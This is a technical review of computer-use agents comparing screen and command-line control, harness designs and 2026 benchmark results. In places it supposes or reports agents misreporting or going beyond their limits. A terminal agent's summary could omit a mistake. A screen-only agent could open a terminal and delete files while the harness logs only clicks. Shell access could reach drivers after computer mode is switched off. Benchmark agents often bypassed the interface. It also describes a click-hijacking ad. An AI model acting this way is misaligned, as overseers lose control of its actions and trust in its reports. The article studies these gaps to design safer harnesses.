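Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks something and later acts as if it were still true. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for web pages. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent looks and s_u its state when the agent acts. Bind(a, s) is the control or value that action a refers to in state s. The action goes wrong when

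```
s_c ≠ s_u   and   Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)
```

In the example, the same click would land on "Export" at 0.0 seconds and on "Yes" at 6.5 seconds. This can happen by accident, but an attacker can also exploit it. Jiang and colleagues found an advertisement on the Forbes homepage that loads late and covers part of the page, so a click meant for the article can open the advertiser's site.

All ten open-source agents tested failed on at least one kind of change. When the layout moved, the result depended mostly on how the agent clicked. Agents that clicked at coordinates hit whatever had moved there. Agents that tied the click to a particular element usually hit the right one or, if it had disappeared, got an error. One agent, Midscene, read the page's structure but still clicked at coordinates, and it was as fragile as the agents that had only screenshots.

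Tying a click to an element doesn't help when the element stays in place but the information the agent relied on changes. In one test, the agent's task was to buy a ticket if the price was no more than $600. The price was $500 when the agent looked and $700 when it clicked, though the Buy button hadn't moved. In another test, a one-time login code expired before the model had chosen its next action. If the model takes longer to act than the code stays valid, every retry can fail the same way.

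### Checking again just before the click

The usual remedy is to check the target again immediately before acting and cancel the click if it has changed. Xu's version takes a new screenshot and compares the 160×160-pixel patch around the target with the same patch in the old one. It also cancels if more than 0.2% of the rest of the screen has changed, or if a new window's title contains a word such as "warning". These checks add less than a tenth of a second. Asking a model to look again would add about five seconds, creating a new gap between looking and clicking nearly as long as the old one.

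The check caught the change in all 180 trials in which Xu made a window appear between the look and the click. It raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but those ran on a quiet desktop. On a 1920×1080 screen, the 0.2% threshold is about 4,100 pixels, the area of an icon 64 pixels square. A playing video or a rotating advertisement could exceed that constantly and block every click. A price change from $500 to $700 alters only one digit, and the check would allow the purchase unless that digit is close to the button. Comparing pixels also can't detect invisible changes, such as a new destination behind the same button.

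For web pages, Jiang and colleagues have the browser record changes to elements, text and sizes while the model is choosing an action. Just before the click, the harness checks the record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. This catches a price that changes while the model is choosing. It also cuts the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. It can't remove that gap entirely, because browsers have no standard way to freeze a page while an outside program decides. On a news site that updates often, the user might get a lot of alerts.

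agent-desktop looks for the same control again before it acts, by application, role, name and position, and returns the error `STALE_REF` if the control has changed. That would protect the bookkeeper from a button that has moved. The comparison doesn't include the figures displayed next to the button, so an agent that must respect a price limit or an account balance has to read that value again as well.

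These checks are harder to apply when the agent sends actions in batches. If it requests File, Export and PDF together, the first click is supposed to change the screen, so the harness can't reliably check the second click against the original screenshot. If the application has a usable accessibility tree, the harness can look up each control by name again before clicking it. Otherwise, it is safer to end the batch and take a new screenshot before any click that can't be undone.

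A command line avoids the problem of aim, since a command refers to a file by name, but the problem of timing remains. Programmers first met that problem with files, because the name a program had checked could refer to a different file by the time the program opened it. Operating systems deal with this by letting a program keep a direct reference to the file, or by combining the check and the action in one operation. If the bookkeeper's agent lists the folder and writes its rename command six seconds later, somebody may have added an invoice in between. The script can recheck each name milliseconds before changing it, without using a model.

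## Passing the work to a command line

An agent that uses a command line doesn't have to aim a mouse pointer, but it usually gives up the picture of the screen. It can pass the command line a single command, a script, a call to a ready-made skill or the whole job, and how much of the work anyone else can follow depends on which of these it passes.

| Form | What goes in | What runs | What comes back | What the outer program can see |
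|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | A line or more of shell text | The shell and any program it starts | Output, error messages, an exit code | The full command before it runs |
| Code-execution harness | A script | The script, on a live desktop or browser | Text, plus screenshots if the script asks for them | The full script, but not each click as a separate request |
| Skill | A named command with its settings | Fixed code for one application | Structured data, often a finished file | The command, but not the steps inside it |
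| Terminal agent | A task in words | Another agent with its own model and harness | A final report | The task, the report and perhaps a log |

### Shell commands

In the simplest form, the model writes a shell command and the harness runs it. The shell returns the command's output, any error messages and an exit code, which by convention is 0 for success and any other number for failure. OpenAI runs such commands in a container, a closed-off workspace on its servers with its own files, optional database storage and restricted network access. The bookkeeper would first have to upload the 200 invoices to the container. A terminal agent on the office computer can work on the real folder, which is more convenient but riskier.

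The harness can read a command before running it, but a short command can do a lot. For example, `python tidy.py` runs whatever code is in `tidy.py`.

### The bookkeeper's job in the shell

Suppose the invoices are PDF files in one folder, and every name should start with 2026. The agent lists the folder, counts 200 files and sends this script:

```
cd /home/office/invoices || exit 1
failed=0
for f in *.pdf; do
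    case "$f" in 2026-*) continue ;; esac
    if [ -e "2026-$f" ]; then
        echo "name already taken: $f"; failed=1; continue
    fi
    mv -- "$f" "2026-$f" || failed=1
done
ls 2026-*.pdf | wc -l
exit $failed
```

The `mv` line renames the files, and most of the rest handles possible errors. The first line stops the script if the folder doesn't exist, because otherwise it would rename the PDFs in whatever folder the shell was in. The `case` line skips files that already have the year, so rerunning the script after an interruption doesn't produce names like `2026-2026-scan014.pdf`. The `if` block keeps the script from overwriting an existing file. The script needs the `failed` variable because a shell loop returns the exit code of the last command it ran, so a success on file 200 would hide a failure on file 57.

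If the command succeeds, the model receives the number 200 and an exit code of 0. Doing the same job in a file manager could take 800 inputs, four for each file. Xu measured six and a half seconds between screenshot and click, and at that rate the 800 inputs would take nearly an hour and a half. Sending the four inputs for each file as one batch would cut that to about 22 minutes.

The script can't check whether 2026 is the right year, because the date appears only in the scanned images. If three of the scans are invoices from December 2025, it labels them 2026 and still returns 0. An agent that renamed the files by clicking, without opening them, would make the same mistake.

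The figures are just as quick to get if the accounting program keeps them somewhere readable. Suppose it uses SQLite, a common format that stores a whole database in one file. The agent looks up the names of the tables and columns, then extracts one month:

```
sqlite3 -readonly -csv books.db \
  "SELECT account, amount FROM entries WHERE month = '2026-11'" > november.csv
```

A short Python script then copies the rows into the spreadsheet and prints their total. Including the checks, the job takes perhaps eight commands.

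The digits are exact, but they may not mean what the agent assumes. The amounts could be in pence, or the table could include cancelled entries that the program leaves out of its reports. The agent can check its total against one from the program's own report, which the bookkeeper may have to supply. The `-readonly` setting stops the command from writing straight to the database, which would bypass any checks the accounting program makes on what people enter through its windows.

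An old accounting program may allow none of this, in which case the shell can start and stop the program but can't get the figures out. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGUI*, see this as a basic limit of command-line agents, which they think cover "only a narrow slice of real applications". Their system runs on phones, where apps tend to be more closed than on a desktop. It uses commands where an app accepts them and taps and swipes elsewhere.

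### Scripts that can also use the screen

A code-execution harness can do more, because its scripts can also operate windows. In OpenAI's version, the model calls a tool whose only input is a script. The harness forwards the script to a service that runs it on an isolated desktop or in an isolated browser. The script uses one helper to return text and another to return images, so the model gets no picture unless the script uses the second. Windows and variables can persist between calls, so a script can use a list of file names that an earlier one built.

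Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGCUA*, describe an open system of this kind, in which one Python program can mix clicks with shell commands and use a command's exit code to decide what to click next. They write what the model receives after each step as

```
o_{t+1} = ( e_t , { v_q(s_{t+1}) : q in q_t } )
```

Here e_t is what the program printed, and s_{t+1} is the state of the computer afterwards. The set q_t contains the views the model requested, which can be a screenshot, the accessibility tree, both or neither, and v_q produces each view from the computer's state. In a direct loop, the harness fixes q_t as the screenshot. With shell commands alone, q_t is always empty. A code-execution harness lets the model choose q_t, so the model can save time by skipping a screenshot, but that screenshot might have shown the warning that the month is still open.

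Suppose the accounting program has only windows, and its report has 400 rows and shows 30 at a time. The model could send a script like this:

```
repeat up to 20 times:
    capture the report window
    if the picture is the same as the last one: stop
    press Page Down and wait half a second
return all the different pictures to the model
```

One call returns all 14 screens, whereas a direct loop would need a model call for nearly every screen. The model still has to read the figures from the images. A second script can enter the figures in the spreadsheet, add them up and compare the sum with the total at the bottom of the report.

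GPT-6 Astra wrote similar programs in Zhou and colleagues' tests. To inspect a 3D object, it collected 25 views, cropped them, arranged them on one numbered sheet and then requested a single image. In an email task, its script copied the draft out of the window, compared it with a saved version and clicked Send only if the two matched.

Without the model, a script can decide only what it can compute. It can easily check whether two pictures are identical, but it can't readily tell from a screenshot alone whether a button is greyed out, so it may have to stop and let the model look. For this reason, the version that Zhou and colleagues built for people's own computers also gives scripts the accessibility tree.

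A script is harder to supervise than individual clicks, because the harness no longer receives each click separately and a reader can't always tell which branch the script will take. The service that runs the script therefore has to enforce rules such as "never click Send". OpenAI tells developers to apply permission rules and limits on time and network access in that service.

Zhou and colleagues also have the model write a short statement of intent before each program. One statement summarized 64 lines of code that changed the status of 29 sales leads and left the customer details unchanged. The statement is much easier to read than the code, but the same model writes both, so a reader can't rely on the statement to confirm what the code does. Their test environment also took a screenshot after every step, even when the model hadn't asked for one, so a person could review them later.

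In *HybridCUA* (2026), shell commands and mouse clicks both go through a tool called `bash`, so the tool's name doesn't show which kind of action the agent took. The paper classes the clicks as screen actions. Even its runs limited to shell commands can include screenshots, so an agent that a study describes as command-line only may have seen the screen.

### Skills for single applications

Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) argue in *CLI-Anything* that agents should use typed commands wherever an application allows it and fall back on the screen otherwise. Their project builds a set of commands for one application at a time, plus a skill file that explains them to an agent. They call the command set a harness, although it is built around an application rather than a model.

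The builder first looks for a way to use the program without its windows, such as a scripting interface, a readable file format or a mode that runs without a display. The 3D program Blender has a full scripting interface, so its command set includes commands to add an object, assign a material or place a camera. Each command changes a readable text file that describes the scene. When the agent needs an image, the command set turns the description into a Blender script, runs Blender itself without a window and checks that an image file exists. Similarly, the LibreOffice commands build a document, LibreOffice itself exports it as a PDF, and a test can open the PDF to check it.

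The final check matters because a program can return an exit code of 0 without producing anything useful, as Yang and colleagues found in several applications. A person would notice that an exported file was blank, but an agent may receive only the file name and exit code. Yang and colleagues also found that an effect could be present in the project file but missing from the exported result, because the export step had no equivalent for it.

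Some applications need much more work. The card game Slay the Spire II keeps its state inside the running game, so the project added a small program inside the game that reads the state and accepts commands such as `play-card`. For some commands, this program has to press the game's on-screen buttons itself. Yang and colleagues accept that a few applications are too closed even for this, and that some creative work needs visual judgement. An accounting program with an unreadable data format could easily be too closed.

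The project's catalogue had 83 entries, 65 of them its own command sets, and agents made most of the calls to it. This shows the approach is practical for many applications. But the evaluation was based on coverage, usage and recorded demonstrations. It didn't compare how often agents finish the same tasks through commands and through the screen, so the case for trying commands first rests mainly on the design argument.

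Skills are probably the easiest of these forms to supervise. If someone had built one for the accounting program, the harness might receive `books export --month 2026-11`, which the bookkeeper could understand. An expert could review the fixed steps behind it once. That review would be much less useful if the agent could edit the skill or also had an unrestricted shell.

### Handing over the whole job

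An outer program that delegates to a terminal agent describes the result it wants and leaves the commands to that agent.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, run Claude Code or Codex in this way, as a single episode with a limited budget. The outer program sends what they call a contract, with a goal, conditions for success and limits. For the invoices, it might be:

```
Goal:       add "2026-" to the start of every PDF name in the invoices folder
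Done when:  the folder holds 200 PDFs and every name starts with "2026-"
Limits:     do not edit or delete any file; do not touch other folders
```

The outer program also sets the terminal agent's tools, permissions and time limit, which was 30 minutes in the tests. At the end, the agent returns a report of what it did, which files it changed and what problems it met, and the system discards the detailed record of the agent's work.

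A terminal agent's summary can be true and still leave out a mistake. Suppose the agent renames files in the wrong folder, restores their names, and then renames the correct 200 files. It might mention the mistake, but it could also report only that all 200 files now have the right names, which would be just as true as after a clean run.

An outer program could keep the full log, but Ma and colleagues discard it because a growing history makes it harder for a model to keep track of what is finished. Storing the log separately would solve that, though someone would still have to read it.

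### How each design reaches the other

On a real desktop, the two designs overlap, because a direct loop that can reach a terminal window has a command line. A code editor with a built-in terminal gives it the same access, as does the Run box in Windows. The model can click the terminal window, type `rm -r invoices` and press Enter, which deletes the folder, while the harness records only a click, some typing and a key press. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks need both the screen and the shell, includes a run in which the agent used a terminal window on the desktop even though it had a shell tool.

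A command line can also control the mouse. In one of OpenAI's recipes for a Linux desktop, the harness carries out the model's clicks by running commands such as `xdotool mousemove 1400 900 click 1`. An agent with a shell on that desktop could run the same command itself.

Desktop drivers let ordinary terminal agents operate graphical applications. Cua's driver works with Claude Code and Codex, among others. In its first exercise, the agent calculates 6 × 7 in the Calculator application and checks that the window shows 42. Where the application and operating system allow it, the driver does this without moving the user's pointer or bringing the window to the front, so the user may not notice. In *Agentic Computer-Use*, the blogger ndurner shows Claude Code starting this driver and listing the open windows with a one-line shell command. The command appears in the log as an ordinary call to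 the `Bash` tool.

In Copilot CLI, the user types `/computer on` to let the agent click, type, scroll and drag in desktop applications, `/computer show` to see whether this mode is on, and `/computer off` to end it. An organisation can also disable the feature for its staff. Copilot requests approval before it controls an application. Approving a browser can grant far more than approving Calculator, because it may give the agent access to every account the user is signed in to. Turning the mode off doesn't remove other drivers on the computer, and an agent with a shell might still be able to call them.

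On a Mac, a driver started from a shell still needs the Accessibility permission, but an agent that already has it can type in a terminal window without further permission.

The limits on an agent therefore depend on the tools and windows it can reach. If an agent should use only the screen, the developer has to keep terminals off the desktop or restrict the input. OpenAI's practice exercise with a text editor restricts the input. Its driver brings the editor to the front before every action and accepts only one fixed note and the Select All and Save commands, so the agent couldn't use a terminal even if one were open. If an agent should use only the shell, the developer can provide a machine with no desktop or withhold permission to send mouse and keyboard input.

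### Routing between the screen and the shell

Some systems are designed to use both scripts and the graphical interface, and need a way to choose between them. In *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a model called the Orchestrator divides the task into subtasks and assigns each one to one of two agents. The Programmer writes Python or shell scripts for up to 20 rounds, and the GUI Operator works in a direct loop for up to 25 steps. The Orchestrator receives screenshots but can't act on the computer. It has no fixed rule for choosing an agent, so the system's success depends heavily on its judgement. Replacing only the Orchestrator's model with a stronger one raised the share of tasks solved from 43% to 61%.

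When a subtask ends, another model briefly summarizes the agent's record. The Orchestrator receives this summary and a final screenshot, and the system clears the agent's memory. If the Programmer has just renamed the invoices, the screenshot may still show the accounting program, in which case the Orchestrator must rely on the summary alone.

LongHorizon-Harness, which appeared a year later, addresses this weakness by adding an independent check. Its router, the manager, has no access to the computer, not even a screenshot. It works from the original task and a written record of requirements, files and facts, marking each as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It then writes the next contract and picks an executor according to the main change the subtask has to make. Changes to an application or its interface go to an executor with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, while changes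 to files, running processes or code go to an executor with a shell.

An auditor then inspects the result with read-only tools. It can use the executor's report to find the right file or window, but it has to confirm the outcome from the computer itself. The manager marks a requirement as completed only if the auditor's evidence supports it. It then sends another contract, declares the job done, reports that it is blocked or asks the user a question. The bookkeeper's job might go like this:

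| Round | Contract | Executor | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the year to the file names | Shell | 200 PDFs, all with the right prefix |
| 2 | Open the November report and export it | Screen | The file exists, but a warning in the window shows that the month is still open |
| 3 | None: the manager asks whether to use provisional figures, and the bookkeeper agrees | None | Nothing to check |
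| 4 | Put the figures in the spreadsheet | Shell | The total matches the report |

The faster route is sometimes wrong because the task requires a particular method. In one WeaveBench task, the agent had to correct heading styles through LibreOffice itself. Claude Code on its own edited the document's file directly, and the headings looked right, but the run scored 0. With the same model, LongHorizon-Harness made the changes through LibreOffice's windows. The auditor then read the file to confirm that all 15 headings had the correct style, and the run scored 0.89. Ma and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their method, and the zero reflects the benchmark's rule about how to do the work. An office can have similar rules, for instance if its accounting program logs who changed a figure only when the change is made through the program's windows.

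The audit also has gaps. The auditor doesn't receive the executor's full record, so it could easily miss a copy of the invoices that the executor left in another folder. In most of the tests, the manager, executor and auditor used the same model, so they may overlook the same things.

Other systems have no separate router. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a single model that chooses between the screen and the shell for each action. On OSWorld-Verified, shell commands made up 40.7% of the model's actions and appeared in 92.0% of the tasks.

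In one WeaveBench run, Claude Opus 4.7 had about a dozen desktop settings to change. It started by clicking and used a command to check that a change had taken effect. At step 8 it decided that clicking through the rest would be wasteful, so it changed them in one shell loop and used the screen for the three images the task required.

Zhou and colleagues' system can switch between clicks and commands from one line of a script to the next. This avoids a good deal of waiting, but it also removes the natural pauses for a person to step in. In CoAct-1 or LongHorizon-Harness, a developer could have the user approve each subtask before it goes to the screen or the shell. If a script mixes clicks and commands, the user has to approve all of it at once, unless the service running the script pauses it partway for approval.

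## What each design can do, as measured

So far, the argument for trying commands before the screen has been based on how the two designs work. In June, *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that argument by giving agents of both designs the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications.

### The same 440 tasks by screen and by skill

For each task, both designs had the same instruction, starting state and checks. The tasks were originally instructions for clicking through menus, so the team rewrote them to describe only the result. It also dropped tasks that made sense in only one design.

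The screen agents worked in a direct loop on a Linux desktop. The command-line agents used the CLI-Anything skills. They could use the shell to find skills and inspect files, but they had to make every change through a skill or one of the application's own commands. A terminal agent in an office could write a Python script to edit the file, but Zhou and colleagues ruled that out because they wanted to compare interfaces, not programming ability. They set these rules in the agents' prompts, so the comparison depends on whether the agents followed them.

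The full pass rate counts a task only if every check on the final result succeeds.

| Model | Full pass rate by screen | Full pass rate by skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |

The best screen agent beat the best command-line agent by 11 points, 59.1% to 48.2%. This understates the difference between the two designs, because the command-line agent had the newer and stronger model. The three models tested both ways scored 24 to 35 points lower with command-line skills than with the screen. But GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same skills, so a better model can do much more with an incomplete set of commands.

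### Why the runs failed

The team read 80 failed runs from the best agent on each side and gave each failure one main cause. On the command-line side, the skills were the main cause of 93.8% of failures. The command the agent needed either didn't exist or didn't work as documented. One task was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. Every screen agent did this through the menus, but every command-line agent failed because the available commands didn't reliably write the labels into the saved project.

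A subtler kind of failure involved defaults. When a person adds an object through an application's window, the application usually names it. An agent that creates the object with a command may have to supply the name itself, and it can guess one the application would never have used.

Of the screen agents' failures, 61.3% were procedural errors, such as doing steps in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping too early. In the other 38.7%, the agent couldn't find the right menu or setting. These causes overlap, since an agent that doesn't know the procedure also doesn't know which menu to look for. Screen agents had particular trouble with long constructions. When asked for a four-page diagram in the drawing program draw.io, they ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing, while the command-line agents created the pages, shapes and connectors directly.

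Zhou and colleagues added written directions to 176 of the tasks, giving the menu paths, the order of the steps and the dialogs to confirm. GPT-5.4's average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its full pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one extra task.

### What happened when the skills were complete

Adding the missing commands helped, as expected if their absence had caused nearly all the failures. GPT-5.5 compared the checker's code with the skills' code and judged that the skills could reliably satisfy 37.6% of the checks. That is probably a strict count, since the same model had passed every check on 48.2% of the tasks. It then repaired the skills until they could satisfy all the checks and ran the tasks again. The full pass rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, ten points above the best screen agent.

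A command-line agent shouldn't be expected to score 69.3% in ordinary use, because the repairs used the checker's own requirements. If the checker was going to look for a label track in the saved Audacity project, the repair could add a command to write one. Real jobs come with no such list, and the repaired skills might be no better on tasks the checker didn't cover. The experiment estimates how much of the shortfall would disappear if the skills could do everything these tasks required. This gives an upper bound of about 93 tasks out of 440 on what this model could gain from completing the skills.

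Nearly a third of the tasks still failed even though a skill could now satisfy each check, so in those cases the agent presumably chose the wrong commands or combined them badly. A better model could do better with the same skills, so this result isn't an upper bound on what an agent can do through the command line.

The results differ a lot by kind of work. The task counts below follow from the published percentages.

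| Kind of work | Tasks | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Original skills, GPT-5.5 | Repaired skills, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 51 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 49 | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| CAD and 3D | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 39 | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
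| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Presentations | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Communication | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Game development | 19 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All | 440 | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Many of the visual design tasks involved pages, shapes, labels and connectors, which a command can set exactly, so they depended less on seeing the screen than the name suggests. Whether the application's data has a clear structure that the commands expose seems to matter more than whether the finished product is visual.

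Repairing the skills did not improve results on web tasks, and results on spreadsheets and documents got slightly worse. These changes are weak evidence because the groups are so small, and the drop in spreadsheets is only two tasks. The screen agent still stayed well ahead on spreadsheets, which matters to the bookkeeper, although a terminal agent free to write its own script might have closed that gap.

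### Speed against success

An earlier comparison did allow scripts. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 desktop tasks whose results a program can check by reading the application's files and settings. Such checks catch errors nearly invisible in a screenshot, such as two words in one spreadsheet cell that should be in separate cells. On 120 runs that people also graded, the programmed checks agreed with the human verdict 113 times, and a model judging from the screenshots did so 95 times.

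To compare screen and command-line control, Wei and colleagues removed applications that a terminal can't sensibly operate, which left 343 tasks in 14 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted them once by screen and once through Claude Code, where it could freely combine skills, shell commands and Python. It passed 73.0% by screen, taking 622 seconds per task, and 67.2% by command line, taking 141 seconds per task.

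So the screen was a little more successful, even on tasks chosen to suit the terminal, and the command line was more than four times as fast. One way to combine the two is to count successes per hour:

```
successes per hour = (3600 / seconds per task) × pass rate

screen:        (3600 / 622) × 0.730 ≈  4.2
command line:  (3600 / 141) × 0.672 ≈ 17.2
```

This calculation favors the command line, but the only loss it counts from a failed task is the time the agent spent on it. In the same hour, the command-line agent also fails about 8.4 tasks and the screen agent 1.6, and someone has to find those failures.

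Suppose a person needs c seconds to find and redo each failed task. The average time per task, agent and person together, is then

```
screen:        622 + 0.270 × c
command line:  141 + 0.328 × c
```

The two are equal when c is about 8,300 seconds, or 2.3 hours. If a failure takes less time than that to fix, the command line is still faster overall. But the bookkeeper's time is worth more than the agent's. If the agent works overnight, the difference between two minutes and ten matters little, and the better agent is the one that leaves 27 failures per hundred tasks instead of 33. The figure also excludes the price of running the model, the harm a failed run may have done, and the applications that Wei and colleagues had to leave out.

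Nor is the ratio stable. The same sum gives quite different answers for other models and for the 440-task comparison:

| Tasks | Model and route | Full pass rate | Seconds per task | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenComputer, 343 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen | 73.0% | 622 | 4.2 |
| OpenComputer, 343 | GPT-5.4, screen | 75.2% | 288 | 9.4 |
| OpenComputer, 343 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, command line | 67.2% | 141 | 17.2 |
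| *GUI vs. CLI*, 440 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen | 49.1% | 245 | 7.2 |
| *GUI vs. CLI*, 440 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, skills only | 25.2% | 209 | 4.3 |
| *GUI vs. CLI*, 440 | GPT-5.4, screen | 59.1% | 456 | 4.7 |
| *GUI vs. CLI*, 440 | GPT-5.5, skills only | 48.2% | 188 | 9.2 |

With Sonnet 4.6, the command line beats the screen by a factor of four in one study and does worse in the other. The tasks differ, but the most likely reason is that the second study allowed the model to use only skills, not scripts of its own. Under that restriction, it was hardly faster than by screen and failed three tasks out of four. The two studies share several authors, and the 440 tasks are largely adapted from OpenComputer's, so the findings aren't independent. They do suggest that "command line" is too broad a category to predict performance, because an agent that can write its own shell scripts works quite differently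 from one limited to a fixed set of commands.

### Phone tasks that favour commands

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest numbers in favor of the command line, from tests on Android phones. Its coding agents received no screenshots and could only send typed commands over Android's developer connection. They succeeded 60.7–68.9% of the time on 45 kinds of task, compared with 22.2–33.3% for agents that used the screen.

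The team chose those 45 tasks to show what commands are good at. They include deleting every file of one type, finding the top three categories of spending, and answering questions that need information from several apps, such as whether anyone sent a text message during yesterday's meetings. No screen agent got more than about 11% of these multi-app questions right. The command-line agents got 26–48% right, so combining information from several apps isn't easy with commands either.

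The command-line and screen agents didn't run on comparable models. Two of the three command-line agents used frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3 Codex, while the screen agents used small open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The third command-line agent used the cheaper MiniMax M2.7 and did about as well as the other two, which makes it less likely that model strength explains the whole gap. But nobody in this study ran Opus 4.7 as a screen agent, which would have been the most useful comparison.

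The difference is smaller on two standard sets of phone tasks designed for screen use. On AndroidWorld, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 71.8%, and the best screen agent that Gu and colleagues ran themselves scored 69.3%. On MobileWorld, the scores were 51.9% and 43.2%. Another screen agent scored 77.6% on AndroidWorld according to its developers, but Gu and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result because the evaluation code isn't public.

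With help from a language model, they also looked for a way to solve each of these tasks by command alone, and three outside professionals reviewed the solutions. They found solutions for 103 of 116 tasks on AndroidWorld and 101 of 117 on MobileWorld, so even a perfect command-line agent would fail about one task in eight. The unsolved tasks included copying a receipt from a photo, drawing freehand and taking a picture.

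### OSWorld 2.0 and tasks that take an hour or more

Everything so far concerns fairly short tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by the Xlang Lab and collaborators, is a benchmark of 108 long tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's instructions, finds receipts in an email account, matches them against bank charges, looks up an employee number in an old report and fills in a clumsy web portal. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. Information is deliberately missing from some tasks, and the agent should ask a simulated user for it.

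A program checks the result at an average of 27 points per task. This gives two scores that people often confuse. The completion rate, also called the full pass rate, counts only tasks in which everything is right. The partial score gives credit for each part that is right, even if the task as a whole fails.

In mid-2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% with a partial score of 49.5%. If a completed task scores 100%, the tasks that Opus 4.8 didn't complete must have averaged

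```
(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%
```

The agent did a good deal of work on tasks it never finished. Whether that work is useful depends on the task. Renaming half a folder of invoices saves somebody time, but an expense claim with a wrong total may take more effort to fix than to write from scratch.

Task length accounted for much of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that analysis completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer. But even among tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, judging by average partial scores. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent clicks where it was when the screenshot was taken.

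In these runs, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and GPT-5.5 about $25. Dividing by each model's completion rate gives roughly $350 and $195 per finished task. Model prices change every few months, so these June 2026 figures may be out of date.

### Newer scores, and why they don't line up

By September, OpenAI had reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a partial score on a later version of OSWorld 2.0, using only a subset of tasks that work without internet access. It isn't comparable to the 20.6% from June because both the measure and the tasks are different.

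| Model | Tasks | Completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108, June version | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | All 108, June version | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline subset, August version | – | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline subset, August version | – | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset, August version | – | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Possibly modified | 41.7% | – |

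The three offline scores can be compared, and they are close. GPT-6 Astra's clearer advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was speed. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol took about 75.

A partial score of 72.6% doesn't show how many tasks Astra completed. If its unfinished tasks averaged 43%, as Opus 4.8's did in June, it would have completed about 52% of tasks. If they averaged 60%, it would have completed about 32%. Both figures are well above 20.6%, but a firm needs the actual completion rate to know how often it can leave an expense claim to the agent.

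AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), a leaderboard that collects published scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a completion rate of 41.7% when every check is required, twice the June record. However, OpenAI notes that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. Some of the increase may therefore come from changes to the test, though the real improvement is probably still large.

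The harness can also affect these scores. Ma and colleagues' LongHorizon-Harness, which hands out one subtask at a time and checks each result independently, raised the completion rate of Qwen 3.7-Plus from 2.8% to 8.3% on the full benchmark, and that of Claude Opus 4.7 from 20.0% to 34.3% on a 34-task subset. With Qwen, the system could send subtasks to a shell as well as to the screen, so the checking may not explain the whole gain. A score on OSWorld 2.0 reflects the harness, tools and budget as well as the model.

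None of these numbers covers Gemini 4 or November's two big releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1's, and Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026) puts the price 20% lower. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Such changes should make long tasks faster and cheaper, but they don't show that an agent completes more of them. Gemini 4 Argon did well in the Artificial Analysis test of browser-based office work, but that result is no substitute for a score on OSWorld 2.0.

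### Is computer use largely solved?

People who think agents can already operate a desktop well can point to OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the original benchmark. In June, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%, Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, which leaves little room for improvement. The title of the Artificial Analysis test also calls browser-based office work solved. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it could fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026).

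Sceptics reply that agents get much of their success by going around the interface, and *OSWORLD 2.0* has the best evidence for this. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, although the benchmark was meant to test operating a desktop. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% on these and 37% on using the interface. In about a third of 216 runs by these two models, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see. The effort figures come from one run per model, and they are at least as much evidence that models differ as that agents generally avoid the interface.

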